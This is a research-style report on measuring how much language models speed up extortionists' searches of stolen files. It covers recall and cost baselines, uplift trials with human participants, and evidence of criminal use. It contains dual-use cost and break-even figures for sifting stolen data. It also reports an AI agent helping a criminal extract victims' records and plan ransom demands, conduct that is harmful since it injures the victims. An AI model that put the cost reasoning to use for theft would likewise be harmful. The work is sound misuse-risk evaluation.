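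For fixed budgets, Huo and colleagues give each find a weight that depends on when it occurs. A simple budget gives every find up to the limit a weight of 1 and every later find a weight of 0. Another common scheme divides each find's value by a logarithm based on its position, so a valuable file counts fully in first place, half in third and a third in seventh. This scheme is closer to the extortionist's interest, but a tester would still need to justify the particular weights.

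A fixed budget also prevents a search from scoring higher just by reading more. In one experiment, Huo and colleagues ended each search after 20, 30 or 50 irrelevant documents in a row. Searches based on several reworded queries found the most, but each new find reset the count, so they also used more model judgments than a search based on a single query.

Recall measured at two reading budgets can put a lower limit on the speed-up. Dimm asked an audience of lawyers and litigation-support staff to write keyword queries, then compared the queries with a classifier. On a biology topic, reading 3,000 documents with the classifier gave higher recall than reading 6,000 with any of the queries. The classifier therefore needed less than half as much reading to match the best query's recall at 6,000 documents, even though nobody traced the full gain curve for the queries.

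### The same recall and the same final check

Suppose the CAL user in the example doesn't know when to stop and carries on to 90% recall, while the model's user stops at 80%. Their searches take 27 and 13.9 hours, an apparent speed-up of about two, even though both reached 80% equally fast. The tester should therefore read both times off the gain curves at the same recall, regardless of where each person stopped.

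A search that stops before reaching its target recall needs the opposite correction. *On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review Workflows* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) adds a "failure cost", which is the extra reading needed to reach the target by continuing down the software's ranking. This makes searches that stop early comparable with those that stop late. It works only if more reading would eventually reach the target. If a search has permanently discarded a valuable file, or a reader has rejected it, the tester should report that the search never reached the target recall.

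Both searches also have to include the same final human check. If somebody reads the flagged files only in the baseline search, the model appears faster partly because its search leaves out that work.

### From 62 times to about 1 in the Redgrave study

Dividing the human team's 1,123 hours by the 18 hours that lawyers spent on the model's review gives a ratio of 62. But the two reviews had different recall, and only the team's hours include time for a person to judge every document.

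It is also unclear which documents the 1,123 hours cover. Keeling attributes them to the active-learning review, which suggests they cover the 34,409 documents the team read in the software's order, at about 31 an hour. If they also cover the 10,595 documents the team labelled afterwards, the pace was about 40 an hour, the original review took about 860 hours, and the ratio is 48.

S-CAL is a better baseline because it roughly matched the model in Cormack and Grossman's reanalysis. Labelling the 2,000 documents S-CAL learned from would take 50 to 65 hours at the team's pace, so the model was about 3 to 4 times as fast. The two searches have about the same recall, and neither includes a final human check.

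Neither Keeling nor Cormack and Grossman publish this ratio, which combines the hours from one with the accuracy from the other. It assumes that people labelling for S-CAL would work at the team's pace, that installing the software and briefing the labellers would take no extra time, and that the 18 hours cover all the human work the model needed.

People then read the documents the software flags. The model flagged about 10,000, which would take another 250 to 330 hours to read. The table includes that time where it applies.

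| Comparison | Baseline hours | Model hours | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Team's checked results against model's unchecked results | 860–1,123 | 18 | 48–62 |
| Team against model, both checked | 860–1,123 | 270–347 | 3.2 |
| S-CAL against model, both unchecked | 50–65 | 18 | 2.8–3.6 |
| S-CAL against model, both checked | 302–394 | 270–347 | 1.1 |

The 3.2 in the second row slightly favours the model, because its recall after checking would have been a little lower than the team's. The last row assumes that S-CAL would flag as many documents as the model. For checked results, CAL would be a stronger baseline than either the team's software or S-CAL.

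The ratio of between 3 and 4 depends on reading speed. Everlaw's *A Sprint to the Finish* calls 60 documents an hour a reasonable starting assumption. At that speed, the 2,000 labels would take 33 hours and the ratio would be 1.9. Relativity describes an experiment in which reviewers spent 1,350 hours on about 30,000 documents, or about 22 documents an hour, which would make the ratio 5.

Measuring cost in money instead of hours could reverse the result. Yang and colleagues cite rates from about $40 an hour for contract attorneys to as much as $1,000 for senior associates. At those rates, the 18 hours of lawyer time used with the model would cost $18,000, while the 2,000 labels would cost at most $2,600. Excluding the cost of the software, the model saves money only if the lawyer's hourly rate is less than about three times the reviewer's. A criminal gang's labour costs are harder to know,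 but people who understand the victim's business may be scarcer than people who can read the documents.

Elapsed time gives another speed-up figure. According to Keeling, the 24 reviewers finished in seven working days, while 18 hours of one lawyer's time is a little over two working days. If the lawyer worked on nothing else and the model ran overnight, the model took about a third as long as the team, even with no human check. A gang whose stolen passwords will soon stop working would care more about elapsed time than total labour.

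### A cost model

The cost of a search with a language model has three parts:

total cost = set-up + N × machine cost per file + F × checking cost per file

N is the number of files in the collection and F is the number that the model flags. If V files are valuable, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate (the share of worthless files that the model wrongly flags), then

F = r × V + f × (N − V)

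Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 files are valuable. A model with 90% recall would flag 900 of them. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it would also flag 9,990 worthless files, so a person would have to check 10,890 in all. A rate of 0.1% would reduce the worthless files to 999 and the total to 1,899. At the Redgrave model's rate of 17%, the total would be more than 170,000.

Sexton's *Anatomy of a Gen AI Review* gives a real example of the work that set-up takes. A company in a contract dispute had 821,523 documents, which its advisers cut to 197,010 with keyword searches and other filters before using a language model. The work took 33 hours of people's time and 14 hours of machine time. Eighteen of the 33 hours went on validation, which a thief could skip. The team tested the criteria in 13 rounds, reading only 206 documents.

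Set-up takes roughly as long for a small collection as for a large one, so uplift grows with the size of the collection. Sexton thinks that for collections of fewer than about 1,000 documents, the time saved may not justify the set-up and validation. Someone searching many collections for the same thing, such as payment cards, could also reuse most of the criteria. Fifteen hours of set-up spread over 100 similar breaches comes to nine minutes per breach.

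The machine cost depends on how much text the model reads and writes, because providers charge by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. DeepakNess' *DeepSeek v4.1 Flash is here with a new price* lists off-peak rates of $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written. At those rates, reviewing a million files costs $285 if the model reads 1,500 tokens per file, including the criteria, and writes 100 in reply.

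Commercial legal tools cost far more. ComplexDiscovery reports prices of $0.11 to $0.50 per document for AI review, or $110,000 to $500,000 for a million documents, and $1.50 to $3.00 per document for human review, or $1.5 million to $3 million. The AI prices include support and a product that lawyers can defend in court, so a tester who used them would greatly overstate a thief's machine costs.

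The table combines the parts, using Sexton's figures of 15 hours of set-up, 60 files an hour and $40 an hour. The CAL column assumes one hour of set-up and twice as much reading as the earlier gain curve shows for finding 500 valuable files.

| | Model, 1% false positives | Model, 0.1% false positives | CAL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Files to read | 10,890 | 1,899 | 3,140 |
| Working hours, with set-up | 197 | 47 | 53 |
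| Total cost | $8,145 | $2,151 | $2,135 |
| Cost per valuable file | $9.05 | $2.39 | $2.37 |

At a 1% false-positive rate, the model takes almost four times as long as CAL. At 0.1%, it is slightly faster and costs about the same. Running the model adds little to the total cost in either case. Reducing false positives from 1% to 0.1% saves about $6,000 in reading costs, so it would be worth paying 20 times as much per file for a model with the lower rate. A test limited to the cheapest model could therefore understate the uplift.

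These figures assume that every file takes a minute to check. Yang and colleagues use separate costs for relevant and irrelevant documents, because a subject line is often enough to reject a document, while a relevant one may need a full reading. Suppose a worthless file takes 10 seconds and a valuable one three minutes. Checking then takes 73 hours at the 1% rate and 48 hours at 0.1%, so better precision cuts the checking time by a third instead of more than four-fifths.

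Their model also assigns separate costs to labelling documents to train the software and to reading documents later. In one simulated search of news articles, they assumed that training labels cost ten times as much as later reading, as they might if an expert made the labels and junior staff read the remaining documents. Stopping the training after 9 rounds instead of 20 and leaving the rest to the cheaper readers cut the total cost by 41%. A CAL baseline that uses an expensive expert to the end may therefore be weaker than it needs to be.

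### The value at which the model pays for itself

Carlini and colleagues asked how much a password would have to be worth before a language model paid for itself. The general formula is

break-even value = extra cost of the model / extra valuable records it finds

They put the answer at $0.40 per password for Enron's email. The rounded figures in their paper give somewhat less, since an extra $60 to $100 or so for about 300 more passwords is $0.20 to $0.33 each. For card numbers they give $4.48, which implies that the model found only about 13 to 22 more. The machine cost of reading the emails is the same whatever the model looks for, so rarer items have to be worth more each to justify it. Looking for both in one pass would spread the cost.

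The cheapest rates have changed little since Carlini and colleagues priced the search with GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They had expected prices to fall, noting that GPT-4o mini was already better at finding passwords than the original GPT-4 and cost less than a hundredth as much. Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written, according to a copy of Google's older price list on Apidog. Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026) gives the same rates for Google's cheapest current model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, although batch jobs cost half as much.

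The next table updates the calculation, assuming that the $60 estimate was for Gemini 2.0 Flash and that the newer models would use the same number of tokens and find the same 300 extra passwords.

| Model and rate | Cost for Enron's email | Break-even value per password |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2025 | $60 | $0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, standard | $60 | $0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, batch | $30 | $0.10 |
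| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $90 | $0.30 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | $180 | $0.60 |

Models available at a given price have improved. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) reports DeepSeek's finding that its new cheap model outperforms its previous Pro model. This matters more for finding the Enron affair, which took an expensive model in 2025, than for finding the passwords. A current cheap model may find the affair too, but this would need testing.

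Prices also go up. DeepSeek had raised its rates the month before this cut, and Morph lists a doubling of the price of Google's flagship model on December 1, 2026. Testers should publish the number of tokens a search used so others can recalculate the cost.

The $0.40 figure leaves out human checking. At 10 seconds an entry, checking the 200 or so extra entries on the model's list would take 33 minutes and cost $22. This adds about $0.07 per extra password, which is a small amount but about 70% of the $0.10 that a batch job now costs.

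### When nobody would have searched

Reporting a speed-up as a ratio assumes that someone would have done the search without a model. Carlini and colleagues argue that for most victims, no one would have. Studying one person's files closely takes more labour than it is worth, so extortionists make the same threat to everyone, often to publish gigabytes of data they have barely looked at. In that case the baseline is no search, which takes no time and finds nothing.

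The better model in the table above would be about 350 times as fast as someone who reads all million files, but no thief would spend eight years reading them. We can't calculate a speed-up over the real baseline, because it found no valuable records and so there is no recall above zero at which to compare the two.

The tester should instead report how many records the model adds and whether they are worth more than the search costs. If each valuable file in the million-file example is worth $5, the 900 that the model finds are worth $4,500. With 0.1% false positives, the search costs $2,151 and the thief gains about $2,350. With 1%, it costs $8,145, and a thief who knew this would not run the search. A speed ratio doesn't show this change from profit to loss.

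Carlini and colleagues argue that errors matter little, because if 1% or 10% of attempted exploits fail, the attacker loses only that share of the value. That is reasonable when attempts cost almost nothing. But if a search for rare files wrongly flags 1% of the worthless ones, 92% of the flagged files are worthless, and somebody has to read them.

CAL costs as little as the better model in this example, so cost alone doesn't explain why a thief would search only if they had a model. A tester who uses no search as the baseline should give evidence that similar thieves left such files unsearched before they had language models.

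### Reporting a range

No single baseline or recall level is right for every thief, so the result should be a table. The table below uses the earlier 100,000-file example and adds two baselines, reading files at random and a keyword search. The keyword search takes an hour to set up and returns 5,000 files, 400 of them valuable.

| Uplift over | At 50% recall | At 80% recall | At 90% recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
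| CAL | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Keyword search | 5 | 6 | Keyword search never gets there |
| Reading at random | 79 | 96 | 100 |

By quoting only part of the table, someone can claim that the model gives a hundredfold speed-up (the bottom row) or that it is useless (the top left). The rows should stay separate, because an average of 1, 6 and 96 would not describe any actual thief. The tester can say that the CAL row applies to a skilled and patient searcher and the keyword row to most others. Random reading belongs in the table only to show how easy it is to beat.

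Sampling error adds uncertainty to each entry, particularly at high recall, where the gain curve is flat. If CAL's estimated recall of 80% could be off by 5 points either way, reaching a true 80% could require reading anywhere from about 650 to about 960 files. The tester should convert the whole confidence interval for recall into a range of hours before calculating the ratio.

The tester should use the geometric mean to combine speed-ups from several collections. If the model is four times as fast on one collection and four times as slow on another, the geometric mean is the square root of 4 × 0.25, or 1, which means no overall change. The ordinary average is 2.1, which looks like a clear gain. Collections on which one search never reached the target have no ratio. The tester should count them separately, because leaving them out would remove the cases in which the two searches differed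 most.

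## Experiments with human searchers

The speed-ups calculated so far assume that people read at a steady pace and recognise every valuable file they open. Real searchers look for the wrong things, misjudge what they find and stop too early. To measure how much a language model helps them, a tester has to randomly assign people to search with or without one. Researchers have run such trials in biology, cybersecurity, programming and law, though apparently not yet on a collection resembling stolen data.

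### Why a good model may not help its user

A model can do well by itself and still add less than expected when a person uses it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult computer-based biology problems to 57 people with little experience in the field. People who could use several language models were 4.16 times as accurate as people who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63–6.87). But the models alone often did better than the people using them.

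*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) suggests one reason. Novices wrote poor instructions, which led to errors and failed tasks, while experienced competitors gave more technical detail and trusted the answers less.

The same could happen in a search of stolen files, and a comparison of the software alone would miss it. A user who can't describe what a damaging email would look like may get a poor list from a good model. The user may also discard relevant files that the model found, as the Redgrave reviewers did with about a third of the responsive documents. A clever user might outperform the model by following leads from file to file. Keyword searchers vary just as much, and the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study stopped long before they had found what they needed.

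### Trials in biology and cybersecurity

The first well-known trials found little uplift. In 2024, OpenAI tested 100 people on questions about creating biological threats. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that access to GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement over the internet alone, and that the improvement was not statistically significant. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without language models from the summer of 2023. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). With 15 teams, RAND could have detected only a very large effect.

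*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much bigger trial from 2025, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks over eight weeks. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet. But the model group got further on most of the intermediate steps and succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier.

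The trial was less informative than planned because the tasks were too hard. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, by contrast, most of the control group finished the task: three of five people without AI, compared with four of five with it. Participants had two attempts and some help when stuck. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* concludes that a task most of the control group can finish will not reveal uplift. It recommends dividing the task into segments that everyone attempts, even after failing an earlier one.

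The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) shows that this is still a problem. Ten novices used a new model called Beam and ten used an existing one, Kimi K3, in a planning exercise about a dangerous virus. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. A trial of document search can more easily avoid having so many people score zero, because the number of valuable records a person finds rises gradually.

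The trial closest to data theft, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), tested hacking skills. It randomly gave AI access to half of 157 participants, who were either novices or people with technical skills. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. The differences in completion rate were generally not statistically significant, and neither was the novices' gain in speed. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks.

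Comparing only the people who finish can also distort the measured speed-up. If AI lets slower people finish who would otherwise have failed, they lower the AI group's average speed and make the measured speed-up too small. Hong and colleagues avoided this by counting everyone's time up to the deadline, including that of people who never succeeded.

Newer models soon made the hacking result out of date. The participants had up to eight hours and used 2025 chatbots. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers gave the challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run commands itself. Using models available in April 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour with little human guidance, for less than $20 in total. The original trial measured how well people used chatbots, so it was a poor guide to what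 somebody could soon achieve by handing the whole task to an agent.

### Feeling faster without being faster

People's own estimates are a poor substitute for measured time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. Afterwards, the programmers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer when AI was allowed.

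The programmers had defined each task before the coin flip, so using AI could not change what counted as a finished task, for example by leading them to split it up. They had also predicted how long each task would take. Becker and colleagues analysed the logarithm of completion time and used these predictions to adjust for difficulty, making the estimate more precise.

METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

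METR thinks the true speed-up was larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some participants worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so their time on each task was hard to measure. A participant in the first trial also described holding back important tasks, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, so the 19% slowdown may be somewhat overstated too.

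In a later survey by METR (2026), 349 technical workers reported a median threefold gain in speed. Their median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Newer models may well have made people much faster, but a survey can't establish by how much.

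A search trial should assign the same task to everyone, so that participants can't withhold the files that AI would help most with. It should also ask participants to estimate their recall and the time they saved, to show whether the model makes them overconfident. Researchers should calculate the actual speed-up from the computer's log.

### Law students with and without AI

Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes a randomised trial that four University of Minnesota professors ran with about 100 law students and published in April 2026. Students had up to 75 minutes to explain a legal rule from five supplied sources, and only one group could use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. That group wrote better memos and finished faster. It also did better on a later memo that both groups wrote without AI.

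AI improved the weakest students' work but may have made the strongest students' work worse, so an average across everyone could hide a loss among skilled searchers. When both groups used AI to revise the later memo in 20 minutes, their memos often got slightly worse. The trial also provides little evidence about finding documents, because the students received all five sources at the start.

### Designing a search trial

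A trial could recruit people at two levels of skill, such as office workers with no search training and professionals who search documents for a living. It could add a third level for people who use language models every day. Before the trial, everyone should take a short search test and agree to join whichever group they are assigned to. The tester then assigns people at random within each skill level, so that one group doesn't get most of the experts by chance.

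Three groups of people and one set of automated runs would cover the main comparisons:

| Group | Tools | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | Keywords, filters and reading | The customary baseline |
| Trained classifier | The same tools plus CAL | What older software adds |
| Language model | The ordinary tools plus a model | Uplift over ordinary search, and any advantage over CAL |
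| Model alone | The same written task, with no human help | What people add to the model or lose from it |

The model group keeps its ordinary tools because a thief would keep them too. The automated runs cost little, so the tester can repeat them many times to see how much the model's results vary.

All participants search the same lawful collection, which contains planted and naturally occurring valuable records. They receive the same written description of what counts as valuable but no suggested search terms. They should not be told how many valuable records there are, since a thief would not know when the search was complete.

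Each person must search for the full eight hours, spread over two days to limit fatigue, and marks valuable files as they find them. The computer logs when each person opens and marks a file, and the tester uses the log to work out when each person reached, say, 20 valuable records. People who never reach 20 stay in the analysis, with a time of "more than eight hours". A bonus for each valuable record and a deduction for each worthless one would discourage people from marking everything.

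The people who score the files should not know which group each file came from or see the model's explanations. Hong and colleagues blinded their scorers by mixing laboratory samples from both groups before assessment.

Before recruiting anyone, the tester should register the main measure, the statistical test and the rules for excluding people. Otherwise, the tester could compare several analyses and report whichever result was more convenient. In Hong and colleagues' cell-growing task, for example, the difference among all participants just missed the usual threshold for significance (69% succeeded with a model and 55% without, p = 0.059), but the difference among those who attended nearly every session was significant (80% and 63%, p = 0.025).

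Experts should register predictions as well. In Hong and colleagues' trial, specialists and skilled forecasters expected 27% of the model group to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual share. Without those forecasts, readers might have called the result obvious.

### How many people the trial needs

Completion times vary widely, and a few people take far longer than the rest, so statisticians usually analyse the logarithm of time. If σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm and g is the speed-up the tester wants to detect, then

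people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (ln g)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a speed-up of size g.

Suppose σ is 0.7, which means that about two-thirds of people take between half and twice the typical time. The formula then gives about 16 people per group for a doubling of speed (ln 2 ≈ 0.69) and about 155 per group for a 25% gain (ln 1.25 ≈ 0.22).

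| Speed-up to detect | People per group | With a stricter 0.5% threshold | If σ is 1.0 instead of 0.7 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 times | 16 | 27 | 33 |
| 1.5 times | 47 | 79 | 95 |
| 1.25 times | 155 | 262 | 315 |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends the 0.5% threshold for new causal claims. A pilot is worthwhile because a tester who guesses σ wrong may recruit only half the people needed, as the last column shows.

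With two skill levels, three groups and 16 people in each combination, the trial needs 96 people. It could detect a doubling of speed at each skill level, or a speed-up of about 1.6 times with both levels combined. Showing that novices gain more than experts would take many more people. If the true speed-ups were 2.2 times for novices and 1.4 times for experts, as in the hacking trial, the tester would need about 75 people in each of four groups, or 300 in all.

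The test would need fewer people if each person searched two collections, one with the model and one without. If people's speeds on the two collections have a correlation of 0.5, detecting a 25% gain takes about 77 people in total instead of 310. However, people may learn from the first search what to look for in the second. The tester would have to vary the order of the tools and collections, and even that may not remove the effect if people learn more from using one tool than the other.

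Paying 96 people $50 an hour for eight hours of searching and four of training would cost about $58,000, not including labelling the collection. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026). A search trial should be much cheaper because it needs no laboratory, although building a good answer key could easily cost more than paying the participants.

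### Which way the errors go

If participants have had too little practice with a language model, an experiment will understate the uplift for an experienced user. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training, but 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, even though photographs might have helped the models diagnose problems. Too little practice with CAL makes uplift look larger, so both groups should first practise on a separate collection.

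Refusals also make measured uplift smaller than it would be for a thief with access to a model that refuses less. In the hacking trial, half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts. By contrast, about 90% of the participants in Zhang, Knight and colleagues' study reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information. A search trial that uses a lawful collection could overstate uplift if the model searches old company email but would refuse to search obviously stolen files. The tester should log refusals and report how much time they added, without publishing how anyone got around them.

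Models also change while a trial is under way. Hong and colleagues added two new models during their trial, and one researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues found that a model had begun refusing more requests partway through a study. Testers can prevent such changes by fixing the model version, but by the time a trial is published, its results will usually understate what the latest models can do. If the collection stays private, testers can rerun the model-alone test on each new model in a day or so, whereas repeating the human trial would take months.

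Uplift also looks smaller if people in the control group secretly use AI. Hong and colleagues blocked AI on the devices and the network, yet 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted using it to help them study. Search engines that answer questions with AI make this harder to prevent. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also warns that people who know each other may share information across groups. Some of the researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest letting participants admit to cheating afterwards without penalty, so that the tester can check whether the cheating changed the result.

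Participants' enthusiasm probably makes uplift look larger, because people know whether they are using a language model and those without one may try less hard. The risk is greatest when participants want a particular result. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five people reproduced the results of 20 scientific papers and worked faster with AI agents, but all five were co-authors of the study. Hiding the model's name, as the Beam trial did, helps only when every group has a model.

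The hardest error to correct comes from using volunteers in place of criminals. A gang that has searched many victims' files would search better without a model than a volunteer would, so the trial would overstate the gang's uplift. A gang that can't read the victim's language might gain more from a model than volunteers reading their own language would. Criminals may also work harder because they have more at stake, but this could improve their searches both with and without a model, so its effect on the ratio is unclear. Recruiting fraud investigators and multilingual searchers would narrow these gaps, but the volunteers would still lack a criminal's motives.

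### Ethics and publication

An ethics board should review the trial before it begins, even where the law doesn't require this. Participants need to know that they will play a thief and may read distressing material, and they must be free to leave without losing the pay they have earned. The people named in the files also deserve protection. The tester can keep the files on supervised machines, prevent copying, and arrange for the model provider not to retain them. Chat logs need the same protections because they may repeat private details from the files.

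The trial also gives dozens of people practice in finding blackmail material. The resulting risk seems modest for keyword search, which most office workers already know, but it grows if the tester teaches participants the most effective ways to use a model. Training should therefore cover general use of the tools, with examples unrelated to theft.

Hong and colleagues had an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assess the risks of publication and authorise it. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board. A search trial could use a similar board of experts in security, privacy and document review, but its funders and the companies whose models it tests should not be able to block publication of results they dislike. Before starting, the tester should sign a contract that guarantees its right to publish.

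The public report should give the number and skills of the participants, the time limit, the model versions, the baselines, the recall and precision of each group, the costs and the refusal rate. Readers need these to interpret an uplift figure, and companies often leave them out. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that it was often impossible to tell from a company's report whether participants had a day or a week.

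The report should omit the instructions that worked best, the detailed tool set-up, successful ways around refusals and anything that identifies people in the files. The planted records should also stay private, because publishing them would spoil the collection for later tests. These omissions make the trial harder to repeat. Paskov and colleagues suggest tiered access, which lets vetted researchers see more than the public. An independent team could then check the answer key and rerun the analysis without the tester publishing details that would help thieves.

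## What a measured speed-up says about misuse risk

A test can show that a language model speeds up the search of stolen files without showing that it makes data theft more harmful. Searching is only one stage of the crime, which also involves breaking in and getting paid, and some thieves skip the search. Criminals already use models to search stolen files, but there is little public evidence of how well this works. The greater danger may be that models make some crimes worthwhile that weren't when people had to read the files themselves.

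### Reported use by criminals

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which runs the model and could investigate the accounts. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who used its coding agent, Claude Code, against at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude extracted thousands of personal records from the stolen data and analysed the victims' finances to decide how much to demand. The ransom notes asked for between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. Claude also wrote "profit plans" listing several ways to make money from the same data, such as blackmailing the organisation, selling records to other criminals, or extorting the people named in them.

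Anthropic's account of a criminal who used Claude to attack 17 organisations in a month shows that a model has sifted stolen data in real crimes. Anthropic does not say how long the sifting took, how many valuable files Claude missed or how many victims paid, so we can't tell how much Claude helped with it. The criminal must have saved a lot of time somewhere, but some of that saving may have come from Claude's help with the break-ins.

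Snape (2026), in *Ransomware’s new AI tactic could inflate cyber claims*, interviewed two lawyers from the firm Kennedys who advise victims. They said in July 2026 that established gangs had recently begun sending victims AI-written analyses of the stolen data and its legal consequences, though the practice was not yet widespread. One analysis quoted the highest theoretical fines, regardless of what kind of data the gang had taken. The lawyers see only what the gangs send, and could not tell whether the gangs had read the documents or even had them. A model could write much of such an analysis by guessing what data a company of that type usually holds. The analyses are therefore weak evidence that gangs sift stolen data, but they suggest that gangs find it useful to appear to have done so.

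Gangs' own claims are the weakest evidence. *ИИ-вымогатели* (Самусенко, 2026) cites researchers at Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, who described a gang called TITAN that claims to process up to 700 gigabytes of stolen data in under an hour. TITAN also says its system finds the files that would most damage a victim's reputation, looks for tax evasion and calculates the largest ransom the victim can afford. The researchers were repeating the gang's claims, and their company sells data-classification software that it recommends to businesses as a defence.

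They also said that in internal chats that later leaked, members of a larger gang, The Gentlemen, had discussed using their own models to find valuable files. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke The Gentlemen* describes what appears to be a partial leak of the gang's chats, in which its operators and partners coordinate break-ins and talk about victims and payouts. Discussing models doesn't prove the gang used them, but its members have less reason to exaggerate to each other than TITAN has in public.

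### Checking TITAN's 700 gigabytes an hour

TITAN is a small gang. IntelFusions' *Small ransomware crew Titan turns its aim on Italy* (2026) attributes 24 extortion claims to it since April 2026. Nine of these named Italian companies on a single day in August, and none of the nine had confirmed an attack. Cyber Security News' *Ransomware Gang Claims AI Can Analyze 700GB of Stolen Data Every Hour* (2026) cites a warning from the security firm Cyberxtron that no independent test has confirmed that TITAN's AI system works. TITAN also has a reason to exaggerate, because the claim is partly an advertisement to the partners who use its tools to carry out attacks and keep 90% of each ransom.

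Some arithmetic shows what the claim would require. Suppose 1% of the stolen data is text, and the rest is images, video, system files and formatting. A token is about four bytes of English text, so

700 GB × 1% = 7 GB of text

7 billion bytes / 4 ≈ 1.75 billion tokens

1.75 billion tokens / 3,600 seconds ≈ 486,000 tokens a second

The system would have to read hundreds of pages, or nearly 500,000 tokens, every second. Reading all 1.75 billion tokens would cost only about $260 at the cheap DeepSeek rate used earlier. But TITAN says it uses its own servers, and a gang this small probably doesn't own enough hardware to run a capable language model that fast.

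More likely, the system discards most files before a model reads anything. If the model reads 2% of the text, it needs to handle fewer than 10,000 tokens a second, which is much more plausible. The headline figure of 700 gigabytes an hour would then mostly describe how fast the servers can scan files. It is equivalent to about 194 megabytes a second, roughly the read speed of an ordinary hard disk.

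Even if the speed is real, it doesn't measure recall, because a program can run faster by discarding more files. If TITAN's filter discards half of the valuable files, recall can't exceed 50%, however well the model reads the rest. The speed claim is better evidence of what TITAN thinks will attract partners than of what its system can do.

### How much faster the whole crime becomes

Extortion with stolen data has roughly five stages: breaking in, copying the files, sifting them, putting pressure on the victim, and collecting the payment. If sifting takes a share s of the total work, and a model makes sifting k times as fast, then

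speed-up of the whole crime = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

When only part of a task gets faster, the rest limits how much faster the whole can get. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If sifting the stolen data is 20% of the work, a 62-fold speed-up, the largest figure from the Redgrave study, would make the whole crime just under 1.25 times as fast. Even instant sifting would only make it 1.25 times as fast, because the other 80% of the work would remain.

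The next table applies the formula to three of the ratios that the Redgrave data can support.

| Sifting's share of the work | Sifting 1.1 times as fast | 3 times as fast | 62 times as fast |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 50% | 1.05 | 1.50 | 1.97 |
| 80% | 1.08 | 2.14 | 4.70 |

The share of the work spent sifting matters as much as the measured speed-up, and the 20% figure is only a guess. Investigators can sometimes use the victim's computer logs to work out how long the break-in and copying took, but thieves usually sift the data on their own machines, where investigators can't see it happen.

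The formula describes one person doing each stage in turn. A gang with specialists can work on all the stages at once, so its slowest stage limits how many extortions it finishes. Suppose a gang can break into ten companies a month, sift the data of eight and negotiate with four. It will finish four extortions a month even if sifting becomes instant. If it could sift the data of only two companies a month, a model that doubled the gang's sifting speed would double its output.

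One story suggests that some gangs are short of people at the final stages. Reuters reported on November 30, 2026 that an American company had given in to a gang's demands, and the gang replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently" (Claims Journal, *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, 2026). This is a single anecdote from the head of Sygnia, a security company that had been too busy to take the victim on as a client. The gang might also have been stalling, or busy reading other victims' files. But if a gang is too busy to collect money, sifting stolen data faster is of little use to it.

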